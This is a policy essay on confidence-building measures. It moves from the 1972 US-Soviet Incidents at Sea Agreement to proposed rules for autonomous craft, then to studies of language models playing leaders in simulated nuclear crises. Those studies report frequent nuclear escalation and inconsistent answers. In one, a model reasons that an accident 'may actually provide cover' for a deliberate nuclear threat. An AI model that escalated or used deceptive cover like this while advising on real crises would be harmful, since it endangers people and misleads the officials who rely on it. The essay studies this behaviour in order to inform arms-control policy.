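In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other on purpose and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, recounts how a Soviet bomber made several close passes over an American aircraft carrier in May 1968, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on board. The United States proposed talks that year. The Soviet Union accepted in late 1970, and the two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

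Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think fear of escalation was probably the main motive on both sides. They also cite a Soviet interpreter who said privately during the negotiations that the admirals worried some of their young captains lacked the maturity or ship-handling skills to operate near American warships far from home. So the Soviet navy wanted rules partly because it could not predict how its own ships would behave, and a commander who deploys autonomous boats is in a similar position.

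Most of the rules are ordinary seamanship. Ships operating near each other must stay well clear and must not get in the way of a formation or of a carrier launching aircraft. A ship may follow and watch another only from a distance that avoids a collision. Captains must announce their manoeuvres with recognised international signals. They must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at another ship's bridge, and pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships.

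According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also normally gives three to five days' notice under the agreement of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchange information about incidents through naval attachés in their capitals, and delegations meet once a year to review what happened. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. The agreement therefore combines constraint, transparency and cooperation measures, but it does not limit the size or weaponry of either fleet.

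It also sets no minimum distances. The U.S. Naval Institute records that the parties settled for general rules of conduct and a promise that they could return to the question. An experienced captain can decide what "well clear" means in a given sea, but someone programming an uncrewed vessel would need a specific distance.

No court enforces the agreement, so it depends heavily on the annual review. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how Vice Admiral Weinel, who led the American delegation at the first review in 1973, told his officers to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to be completely honest. They could be honest because the meeting was about what ships had done in full view of each other.

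The review continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, and then twice more. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that senior officers considered postponing the review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was where the United States could seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow in May but declined most of the social events.

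In 1983 the Soviet navy harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage of a Korean airliner that Soviet forces had shot down. The United States protested through the agreed procedure, and the American fleet commander later recalled that the harassment stopped. Navy Secretary John Lehman said that year that the Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

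### How far incidents fell

Most people who have studied the agreement think it worked. Lehman observed in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, and Winkler, the agreement's leading historian, finds that they dropped substantially in its first decade. Pedrozo reports that two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40. He also partly credits the agreement for the absence of serious incidents during the 1973 Yom Kippur War, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean.

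The 60% fall is less well supported than it looks. Pedrozo takes it from a 2009 article about the South China Sea by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, not from a navy's own count. It is also hard to reconcile with Winkler's book, which lists some 250 hostile encounters before the agreement, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*. The two navies had been confronting each other since the 1940s, but at 100 incidents a year they would have reached that total in two and a half years, so the two figures must measure different things.

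The timing also makes the agreement's effect hard to judge. Redden and Saunders report that maritime incidents fell markedly in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, before any agreement existed. They rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 ships. A comparison that begins around 1970 therefore starts from a peak, and some of the later fall might have happened anyway. Relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972, which could have made captains more careful.

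Nearly all the evidence comes from one side. Reviewing Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, McKinney (2019) accepts that incidents became fewer and less severe, but points out that Winkler used virtually no Russian sources. Winkler's history therefore doesn't show whether Soviet officers agreed about who had broken the rules.

The individual cases are better evidence than the totals, because a practice that stops soon after a complaint is harder to attribute to a general change in relations. These accounts also come from American officers, but they are consistent with how the two navies behaved. The navies were still holding the annual review in June 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* records that twelve NATO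 members eventually signed agreements of this kind with the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement probably reduced harassment, though by an unknown amount.

The agreement covers only the high seas, so it did less where the two governments disagreed about whose waters they were in. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that had entered waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. McKinney reports that the dispute ended the following year in an implicit bargain in which the Soviet Union acknowledged the right and the United States stopped asserting it so provocatively.

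### A proposal for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They offered it as one of several ideas to examine and did not specifically advocate it.

The concern is about forces that meet in disputed areas without being at war. A government can tell a human officer to defend its territorial claims without starting a war, and the officer will use some judgement. An autonomous system carries out its program even when the situation has made the program inappropriate. If it loses contact with its operators, nobody can call it back. A foreign navy watching it also can't tell whether anyone intended what it did.

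An agreement would set rules for how such systems behave near other states' forces, mainly at sea and in the air. It could include advance information about deployments in disputed areas, military consultations and perhaps a hotline for incidents. Horowitz and Scharre see a great advantage in these rules because outsiders, who cannot inspect a craft's code, can still watch what it does. This avoids much of the difficulty of verifying military AI, since a navy can see that a boat has come too close without reading its software.

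The best rules would be ones that states lose by breaking. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a government could announce that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back. If every government did the same, nobody would gain by firing first, and the arrangement would not need a treaty. They compare it to announcing which side of the road one will drive on. They also point out that the old law on capturing merchant ships broke down in the First World War because a submarine that surfaced to follow it risked being sunk. A rule that makes an autonomous boat easy to destroy could fail for the same reason.

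The CNAS paper also considers marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that show how much autonomy they have. Such markings would be easy to add but hard to make credible, because observers can't verify a claim about software by looking at it, as they can see a fighter's missiles when the pilot tips a wing. "Levels of autonomy" are also vague, especially for craft that switch between modes, and even operators have misunderstood their own automated systems. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal others trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

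They also suggest keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones, airline routes or waters that two states both claim. But an accident would be most dangerous where governments disagree about borders, and staying out of those areas could look like giving up a claim. They therefore expect such zones to work best where states already accept that an area is in dispute and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart.

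The proposal attracted some support. At a CNAS event in March 2021, published as *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz welcomed that a commission appointed by the US Congress had taken up several of the paper's ideas. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR thought some maritime systems would be good early candidates for automated tripwires, which are meant to stop software from escalating a conflict without a human decision. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, later funded a CNAS workshop on the subject.

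In a longer study, CNAS (2024) recommended amending existing US–China agreements to cover uncrewed craft and giving the craft standard signals. It also proposed exclusion zones for armed craft and a way to show that an operator has lost control of a craft. Two months later, delegates at the UNIDIR workshop suggested a similar mechanism for signalling unexpected behaviour.

### Encounters that have already happened

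On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it, one fighter hit its propeller, and the drone's operators then brought it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and blamed the drone's sharp manoeuvring. It also complained that the drone had been flying with its transponder off towards an area that Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine. The Pentagon published video from the drone two days later, and the two defence ministers spoke by telephone.

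AI had no known part in this. Pilots on the ground were flying the Reaper, and the alleged recklessness was human. But the incident exposed a gap in the rules. The 1972 agreement, which was still in force, requires aircraft commanders to take great care when approaching the other side's aircraft, but it defines aircraft as manned and warships as having a crew under naval discipline. A lawyer could therefore argue that it protects neither a Reaper nor a crewless patrol boat.

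The general law of the sea does not fully close the gap. According to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, very few laws are written specifically for uncrewed craft, and how the law treats these craft depends on whether they count as ships or vessels. Baker (2025) concludes that maritime law alone is unlikely to consistently deter or remedy harassment by uncrewed vessels that falls short of an armed attack.

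The absence of a crew may also calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then cancelled them, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have decided differently if the aircraft had carried a pilot. But a government that expects a mild response to shooting down a drone has less reason to hold its fire, so uncrewed craft could make shootings more common and each one less dangerous.

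### An uncrewed boat meets a frigate

Suppose a frigate is crossing a disputed sea at 15 knots when its radar shows a small boat five nautical miles to port. The boat belongs to a rival state and is travelling at 30 knots on a course at right angles to the frigate's. Its bearing does not change, which means the two will collide, and at a closing speed of about 34 knots they will do so in nine minutes.

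The international collision regulations require the boat to give way because the frigate is on its starboard side. The frigate should hold its course and speed for the time being, so the officer on watch waits for the boat to turn. If it had a crew, he could call them by radio and look for people on deck. With no one aboard, he cannot tell whether someone ashore is steering, whether the boat has detected the frigate, or whether anybody ordered this approach. He also cannot see whether it carries explosives, and he knows that navies and armed groups have used such boats against ships in the Black Sea and the Red Sea.

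Now suppose both states have joined an autonomous incidents agreement with most of the features CNAS describes. Four days earlier, the rival announced that it would operate uncrewed patrol boats in these waters. The officer can therefore treat the boat's presence as routine, which makes an attack somewhat less likely. But the notice doesn't cover this particular approach, and a state planning an attack could have issued it to hide its plans.

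The boat also carries lights and a radio signal that mark it as autonomous. The officer learns from them that there may be nobody to answer his call, so he should not take silence as a threat. The markings do not show how the software deals with a frigate ahead, or whether a human operator has just taken over.

A minimum-distance rule would help the officer more. Suppose the agreement requires autonomous boats to stay at least one nautical mile from foreign warships. If the boat turns away at two miles, the encounter is over and the officer has seen the rule work. If it crosses the one-mile line without turning, he knows for certain that something is wrong, but he doesn't know what and has less than two minutes left.

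The ban on simulated attacks complicates the captain's decision when a craft approaches fast. Without the ban, the most likely explanation might be a bluff, and he could try to wait it out. If he believes that the rival respects the ban, he can discount a bluff, which leaves a malfunction or a real attack. He should avoid a malfunctioning craft but shoot at an attacking one.

A loss-of-control signal is meant for this situation. Ships that can't manoeuvre already display two red lights, one above the other, and an uncrewed boat could do the same automatically when its navigation fails. A captain who sees the lights would have good reason to turn away instead of firing. But software that has mistaken a frigate for open water will not detect a fault, so it won't switch on the lights. An attacker would also be tempted to use the lights to make the captain hesitate. International law forbids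 some deceptions of this kind in war, but the captain can't rely on that to keep his ship safe.

The hotline might produce an answer within two minutes if the rival's duty officer is watching the same boat, but he would probably have to find out first what the boat was doing. The call would be more useful an hour later, when one government has lost a boat or the other has a damaged ship, and both have to decide how to respond.

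Such an agreement would help most in ordinary encounters, when the boat works properly and the frigate's crew know what to expect of it. These would far outnumber malfunctions, and each one would give the crew less reason to fire early at the next boat. During a malfunction, the crew could tell from the rules that something had gone wrong, but seldom why. A cautious captain would then turn away early, which the collision regulations allow once the other vessel is clearly not giving way.

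### Can software keep a promise that captains made?

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked by putting pressure on individual captains. A captain who broke a rule could expect the other navy to report it to his admiral, and officers could ask him afterwards to explain his thinking. Most captains wanted to avoid this, if only to protect their careers. Software can't be pressured in this way, so the pressure has to fall on the officers and engineers who deploy it, and they may not be able to explain what it did.

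A record of good behaviour is also worth less. Suppose an uncrewed boat has kept its distance in 100 encounters in similar conditions. If its failure rate were 3% or more, a clean record that long would occur less than one time in 20, so foreign captains could be fairly confident that the rate was below 3%. If the owner then updates the software, the 100 encounters describe an earlier version, but the boat looks the same and foreign captains don't know it has changed. States could agree to announce major updates without revealing the code, though they would first have to settle which changes are major.

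A fault in navigation software may also affect every boat in the fleet on the same day, whereas a rash captain endangers only one ship. In a crisis, several boats crossing a boundary at the same time would look very much like a coordinated attack.

In some respects software is easier to govern than a captain. It doesn't get angry, show off or misread orders when tired, and many incidents in the 1960s were deliberate tests of nerve. If an annual review found that boats were turning away too late, their owner could correct all of them with one update, while the Soviet navy had to persuade hundreds of officers. An uncrewed boat may also record everything its sensors detected, which would be better evidence than two captains' conflicting memories.

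But a government would have to be willing to share that record. Weinel's officers could be candid because discussing a collision did not require them to reveal secrets. Explaining why a boat failed to detect a frigate might mean describing the limits of its sensors, which an enemy could exploit. The two sides might agree on what the boat did but never learn why. They could still apply a rule about distance, so the proposal could still work, but the review would do less to reassure anyone about the next encounter.

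### The Vienna Document in 2021 and 2022

All of this assumes that neither side wants a fight. The most serious evidence against relying on CBMs comes from a case where one side wanted one and the measures were far more developed than any proposed for AI.

The current version of the Vienna Document, adopted in 2011, requires states to announce exercises at least 42 days ahead if they involve at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 large artillery pieces. States must also invite observers to exercises with 13,000 or more troops. These rules are much stricter than the Helsinki promise, but they have a well-known gap, because a government that orders an exercise without warning its own troops only has to notify other states when the exercise begins.

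A risk-reduction procedure also lets a state worried about unusual military activity ask its neighbour to explain. The neighbour should reply within 48 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can request a meeting, which may include all participating states.

Ukraine used this procedure in April 2021, when Russia massed troops near its border. Russia did not attend the meeting Ukraine requested. Later that month the Russian defence minister said the troops had completed an exercise and ordered them back to their bases, although much of their equipment stayed behind.

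The forces built up again that autumn. In January 2022 Russia announced a joint exercise in Belarus for February and said it would stay below the Vienna Document's thresholds. NATO's secretary general expected about 30,000 Russian troops there, more than three times the notification threshold. On 11 February Ukraine again asked Russia to explain its activities. Two days later the Ukrainian foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said that Russia had not replied, and he requested a meeting, which Russia did not attend. The exercise in Belarus was due to end on 20 February, but Belarus announced that it would continue. On 24 February Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions, including from Belarus.

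The invasion did not result from a misunderstanding, and better information about Ukraine's intentions would not have prevented it. CBMs help states that want to avoid war show each other that they do. They can't restrain a government that has decided to attack, and such a government can use them to gain time by describing an invasion force as an exercise, giving a false number, or leaving the letter unanswered.

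Marie-France Desjardins warned against expecting too much of CBMs in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, a 1996 study published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Its subtitle refers to "the risks of overselling the process". Horowitz and Scharre adapted their list of types of CBM from this work. Overselling could lead ministers to mistake a full calendar of notifications and visits for safety, and to neglect their defences or the dispute itself. The warning applies more strongly to AI, where there is little experience so far to correct inflated hopes.

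As defenders of CBMs can point out, silence and refusal are also informative. Russia had to ignore a formal question in front of the other OSCE members, which made its claim to have nothing to hide less believable. But refusal was a weak signal by itself. Russia had also stayed away in April 2021, and that build-up ended in a withdrawal, so anyone relying on its silence alone would have predicted an invasion both times. The false figure for Belarus was more revealing, because others could compare it with the troops and vehicles they observed there.

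Ukraine and its partners knew what Russia was refusing to explain, but if a state secretly allowed its patrol boats to fire without human approval, its neighbours might not know to ask about it.

A rule can limit the harm when two governments are willing to confront each other but not to fight a war, as India and China were in the Himalayas in 2020. The CNAS paper points to the fighting there, which the two countries' border CBMs did not prevent. Both sides still generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements of 1996 and 2005, and this probably kept the death toll down.

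### The US–China maritime talks

In 1998 China and the United States signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea. Redden and Saunders describe it as vaguer than the 1972 US–Soviet agreement and lacking its detailed rules. In 2014 the two countries added rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued.

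Redden and Saunders argued in 2012 that a lack of rules was never the main problem. China regards American surveillance off its coast as hostile and illegal, and its forces sometimes created danger on purpose to discourage the flights and voyages. Appeals to shared safety did not work well on officers who believed the risk was useful. One Chinese officer told Americans at a dialogue that his side valued its people's safety but put national security first. Redden and Saunders expected China's interests to change as its own navy operated further from home.

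Pedrozo also objected that a navy-to-navy agreement like the US–Soviet one would not cover the ships and aircraft of Chinese civilian agencies, which were responsible for most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. The same objection applies to uncrewed craft, because a government could avoid an autonomous incidents agreement by giving its boats to a coastguard or a fisheries agency. An agreement would therefore have to cover every uncrewed craft that a state operates or directs, whichever agency owns it.

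Some interest has come from China too. The CNAS paper cites a February 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for CBMs with the United States, including on military AI, and gave the 1972 agreement as an example.

But the channel has closed more than once when it might have been useful. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in April 2001, the two militaries suspended contacts for more than a year, though they held special maritime talks that September. In August 2022 China cancelled the maritime talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The talks resumed in April 2024.

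An uncrewed craft caused a crisis during that gap. In early 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian research craft blown off course, and the United States said it was spying. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined the call. If an autonomous craft went astray, its owner would need to have this kind of conversation.

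In 1980, American officials went to Moscow after the invasion of Afghanistan because they saw the review as a place to press their complaints. China, by contrast, treated the maritime talks as a favour it could withdraw to show its anger. A safety channel lasts longer if both governments think they would lose by closing it, and few will think so if the meetings have never changed anything.

The talks have since become regular again. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, where they reviewed how both sides had applied the rules for encounters and agreed on topics for 2027. Another working group, on crisis communication, met in Washington earlier in November. The Shanghai meeting took place in the same week as a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, so it is weak evidence that the channel would stay open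 in a crisis. The Chinese navy called the exchanges "candid, practical and constructive", according to Arab News (2026). Neither account mentions uncrewed craft, although CNAS had recommended in 2024 that the two countries extend their agreements to cover them.

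## Language models in simulated international crises

Armed forces have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to advise ministers and generals. Outsiders can't see this advice, only what the government finally does, whereas a frigate's crew can watch an uncrewed boat even if they can't read its software. Since 2024, researchers have put such models in invented crises, as national leaders or their advisers, and recorded their choices. Some of these experiments test whether the models escalate. Others test whether a model gives the same answer when it is given the same crisis twice, which matters more for CBMs.

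### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most widely reported experiment. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) matched GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

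On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models moved simultaneously and chose from about 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a 40-turn game between GPT-5.2 and itself, which never went beyond nuclear alerts and posturing. Counting each player separately, Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Both sides also made nuclear signals in 95% of games, which is the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Payne gave the models eight ways to make a concession, and no model ever used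 one. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of being replaced by one that was one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Payne built them into the game, so this figure does not show that the models overstepped their own reasoning, as Jacobs interpreted it in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*. In several games, Claude reasoned that its own accident "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate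 nuclear threat.

Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and its median peak escalation was no higher than nuclear posturing. With one, it won six of eight games and used nuclear weapons in all eight. In one of them, it held back for 18 turns and then struck on the last. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, because only certain scenarios had deadlines.

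### How far the rules explain the escalation

Payne's scoring favours escalation. After each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead ends the game. A concession therefore loses ground unless the other side concedes at least as much. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring is a simpler explanation, since the models could see from earlier turns that restraint lost them territory.

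League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had expected similar results when they set AI players to manage a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. In their first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use occurred only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version a few times and let the players write their own moves, whereas Payne had used a menu, so they can't say which difference mattered.

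Leo Keay found more restraint in hundreds of simulations of concrete scenarios, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. He explains in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that he gave his model doctrine and historical cases and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use was usually limited, and the simulations most often ended in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining. He gives no percentages, so his results are hard to compare closely with Payne's.

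The models' training may also push them towards escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts only in closed meetings. A model trained on public texts therefore learns mainly from the threats. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data to check it. League and Dawson's results also suggest that the same models can find a way out of a crisis when nobody gives them a goal.

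Earlier experiments had found escalation too. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested five models as the governments of invented nations. Each game began with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and another model worked out the consequences of each day's actions, according to a policy brief on the study by Rivera, Mukobi and Reuel. All five models escalated in patterns that were hard to predict, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, put the same two-move crisis between the United States and China to language models and to national-security experts. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or state the players'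 actions directly.

The largest study so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had no opponent and no score. The team, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend one of a few fixed options to a real state. They put every prompt to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

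Nuclear use went from rare to nearly universal and back to under 2% as the researchers changed the rules, which is good evidence that a model's tendency to escalate depends heavily on its situation. These results don't show whether models have become more or less warlike since 2024.

### The same crisis, different answers

GPT-5.2's behavior varied widely with the experimental setup. Payne found that it played passively in open-ended games but ruthlessly when it faced a deadline. In a study by Jensen and colleagues, it hardly ever recommended using nuclear weapons, while in a third experiment it launched a nuclear strike nearly every time.

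*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports that experiment, which tested nine models as advisers to the only nuclear-armed state in a game. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, and the model chose only the last move. A launch won the game at once with no possibility of retaliation, and the instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics. The game had three versions, in which the state was losing, level or winning, and each model played each version 30 times in each of four languages. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which they launched, in English and then in Japanese.

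| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

Three models from one developer were given the same English text about an evenly balanced contest. One never launched, one launched in a third of its runs, and one launched in nearly all of them. Switching from English to Japanese cut Sonnet's launch rate from 93% to 17%. Touchent traced most of this effect to the language in which the model reasoned. In the version where the state was already winning, an English prompt led to launches in 37% of runs when it included an instruction to reason in Japanese, and in 93% when it included an instruction to reason in English. Without either instruction,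 the rate was 40%, so adding the apparently redundant sentence about reasoning in English more than doubled it.

A model can also give different answers to the same question. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues asked five models for written advice on a crisis and compared the answers. All five models' answers varied well beyond differences in phrasing, though less so when the models had a specific incident to respond to. Written answers are hard to compare, so some of the inconsistency might have come from how the researchers measured it. Jensen and colleagues removed most of that doubt by using fixed options and shuffling their order on every run. The newer models they tested still gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72%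 for Gemini.

Requiring five identical answers is a strict test, because a model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row only 44% of the time (0.85 to the fifth power). The more worrying result is that on 24% of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The rate of nuclear threats and use also varied with the country being advised. Averaged over the eight models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, swapped only the country names in a story where a strike would save 1,000 civilians and kill 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the victims were American and in 27 of 32 when they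 were Chinese. The larger Opus 5.5 did not behave this way. This informal test, published on a personal website, is much weaker evidence than the other studies, but it suggests that the differences between versions persist in recent models.

### Why inconsistency matters more than bias

A government can warn a rival about a consistent bias in its software. Suppose two countries use software that recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of crises. Country A's software does so whenever someone has blinded the country's early-warning satellites, and hardly ever otherwise. A can tell its rival this, and the rival then knows to leave the satellites alone. Country B's software recommends a threat about one time in five in any crisis, depending on chance and on how a staff officer phrased the question. B can't give its rival a useful warning because B can't predict what the software will recommend.

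Some of the tested models are closer to B's. DeepSeek was among the quickest to recommend nuclear options, but in 78% of those cases it gave a non-nuclear answer to the same prompt in another run. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of answers. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, but its owner can find out where it is dangerous and disclose this.

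Some of this inconsistency is easy to reduce. If a model gives its usual answer 85% of the time, asking it five times and taking the majority answer will produce that answer about 97% of the time. Operators can also lower the model's temperature, which makes its output less random. But neither remedy helps when the usual answer changes with the wording or language of the prompt, or with the model version. The 2026 experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5, 4.6 and 5.5, so a description of one version's behavior could be out of date within months.

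A government may also have good reason to keep a consistent bias in its software secret. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and exploited its restraint. A state that tells a rival that its software recommends restraint until the last moment may encourage the rival to push until then. This is a reason to ask states to share how they test their systems before asking them to share the results.

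### What the games can and cannot predict

Critics object that nothing is at stake in a game. Panda and Reddie argue that such experiments provide data about language models, not about the people who make decisions in a real war. They are right, so the games cannot be used to forecast how two governments would behave. But a government that takes advice from a model needs data about the model, and nothing is at stake for the model in a real crisis either. It is harder to know whether the model would respond differently to a real crisis than to a game. Touchent framed the choice as a move in an academic game because several models refuse to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the consequences would be real, and the models still escalated.

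League and Dawson showed that prompts steer the results, so it would be unwise to say that language models are simply prone to escalate. But this sensitivity to prompts makes matters worse for a rival, because armed forces won't publish the instructions they give their software. If those instructions largely determine its advice, outsiders can't predict what it will recommend, even when they know exactly which model a ministry has bought.

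Military systems may also behave differently from public models because they have their own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues say that each system needs its own evaluation. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that Payne didn't use the companies' best models, which a defence ministry presumably would use. Keay's results suggest that careful preparation can make a model more restrained. But a foreign government can't see whether a military system has been prepared carefully, and public tests are still the closest thing it has to evidence.

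People escalate in war games too. League and Dawson note that games give human players a strong bias towards action, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models and experts agreed about half the time. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so nobody knows whether officers facing the same questions five times would do better than 43%. But diplomats have long experience of judging foreign leaders, whose temperaments are usually stable, while a model's behaviour can change when its supplier releases a new version. Several ministries may also rely on the same model, so that one odd habit affects advice in all of them at once, whereas one general can object to another's bad advice.

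### What armed forces are known to use

Publicly documented military use of language models is limited. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the US military used Claude during the January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, which led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Claude's developer, Anthropic. It also reports that xAI signed an agreement for the military to use its model, Grok, in classified systems. Payne told Axios that nobody was giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models were already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists".

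These reports show that an armed force has access to the models. They don't show what Claude did in the raid or whether any commander changed a decision because of it. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted by Jacobs, says major powers already use AI in war games, but that it is uncertain how far they use it to support real military decisions. He expects planners to have the strongest incentive to rely on it when they have very little time. Under that time pressure, they are also least able to ask a model the same question five times in different words.

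### Measures that fit these findings

*Exchanging test methods.* Two governments could tell each other how they test decision-support systems without handing over the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or any war plans. Jensen and colleagues recommend practices that would make a useful checklist, such as repeating every question, shuffling the options, varying the state that receives the advice and reporting refusals. Touchent's results are a reason to test in every language the staff will use, and Fitoussi's are a reason to test again after an update. A rival would learn whether, and how often, the other side tests for inconsistency. The rival could try the method on a public model to confirm that it detects inconsistency, but would have to trust that the other side had applied it to the military system. Governments would disclose only a little more than they would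 by publishing good practice in testing, which UNIDIR's delegates found quite acceptable.

Two rival states could run a shared set of crisis scenarios on their own systems and compare how much the answers varied. Each might report the share of scenarios on which repeated runs agreed, and how often rewording a scenario changed the recommendation, while keeping the recommendations secret. Each side would learn how consistent the other's system is, with less risk of revealing a habit that a rival could exploit. Developers' published safety tests serve a wider audience and do not cover the instructions and documents a ministry gives its own system.

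The CSIS and Scale AI scenarios would be a practical starting point because they are public and their writers left out real alliances so that any eligible state could take the leading role. But two experts at an American institution wrote them in English, so a US–China set would need scenarios from both countries in both languages. To check the reported figures, each delegation could bring a working system to an annual meeting and let the other choose ten new scenarios on the spot. Five wordings of each scenario, run 20 times each, would produce 1,000 answers. Using new scenarios would prevent a government from tuning its software to questions it had already seen. Each delegation still couldn't be sure that the other had brought the same system it used in its command posts.

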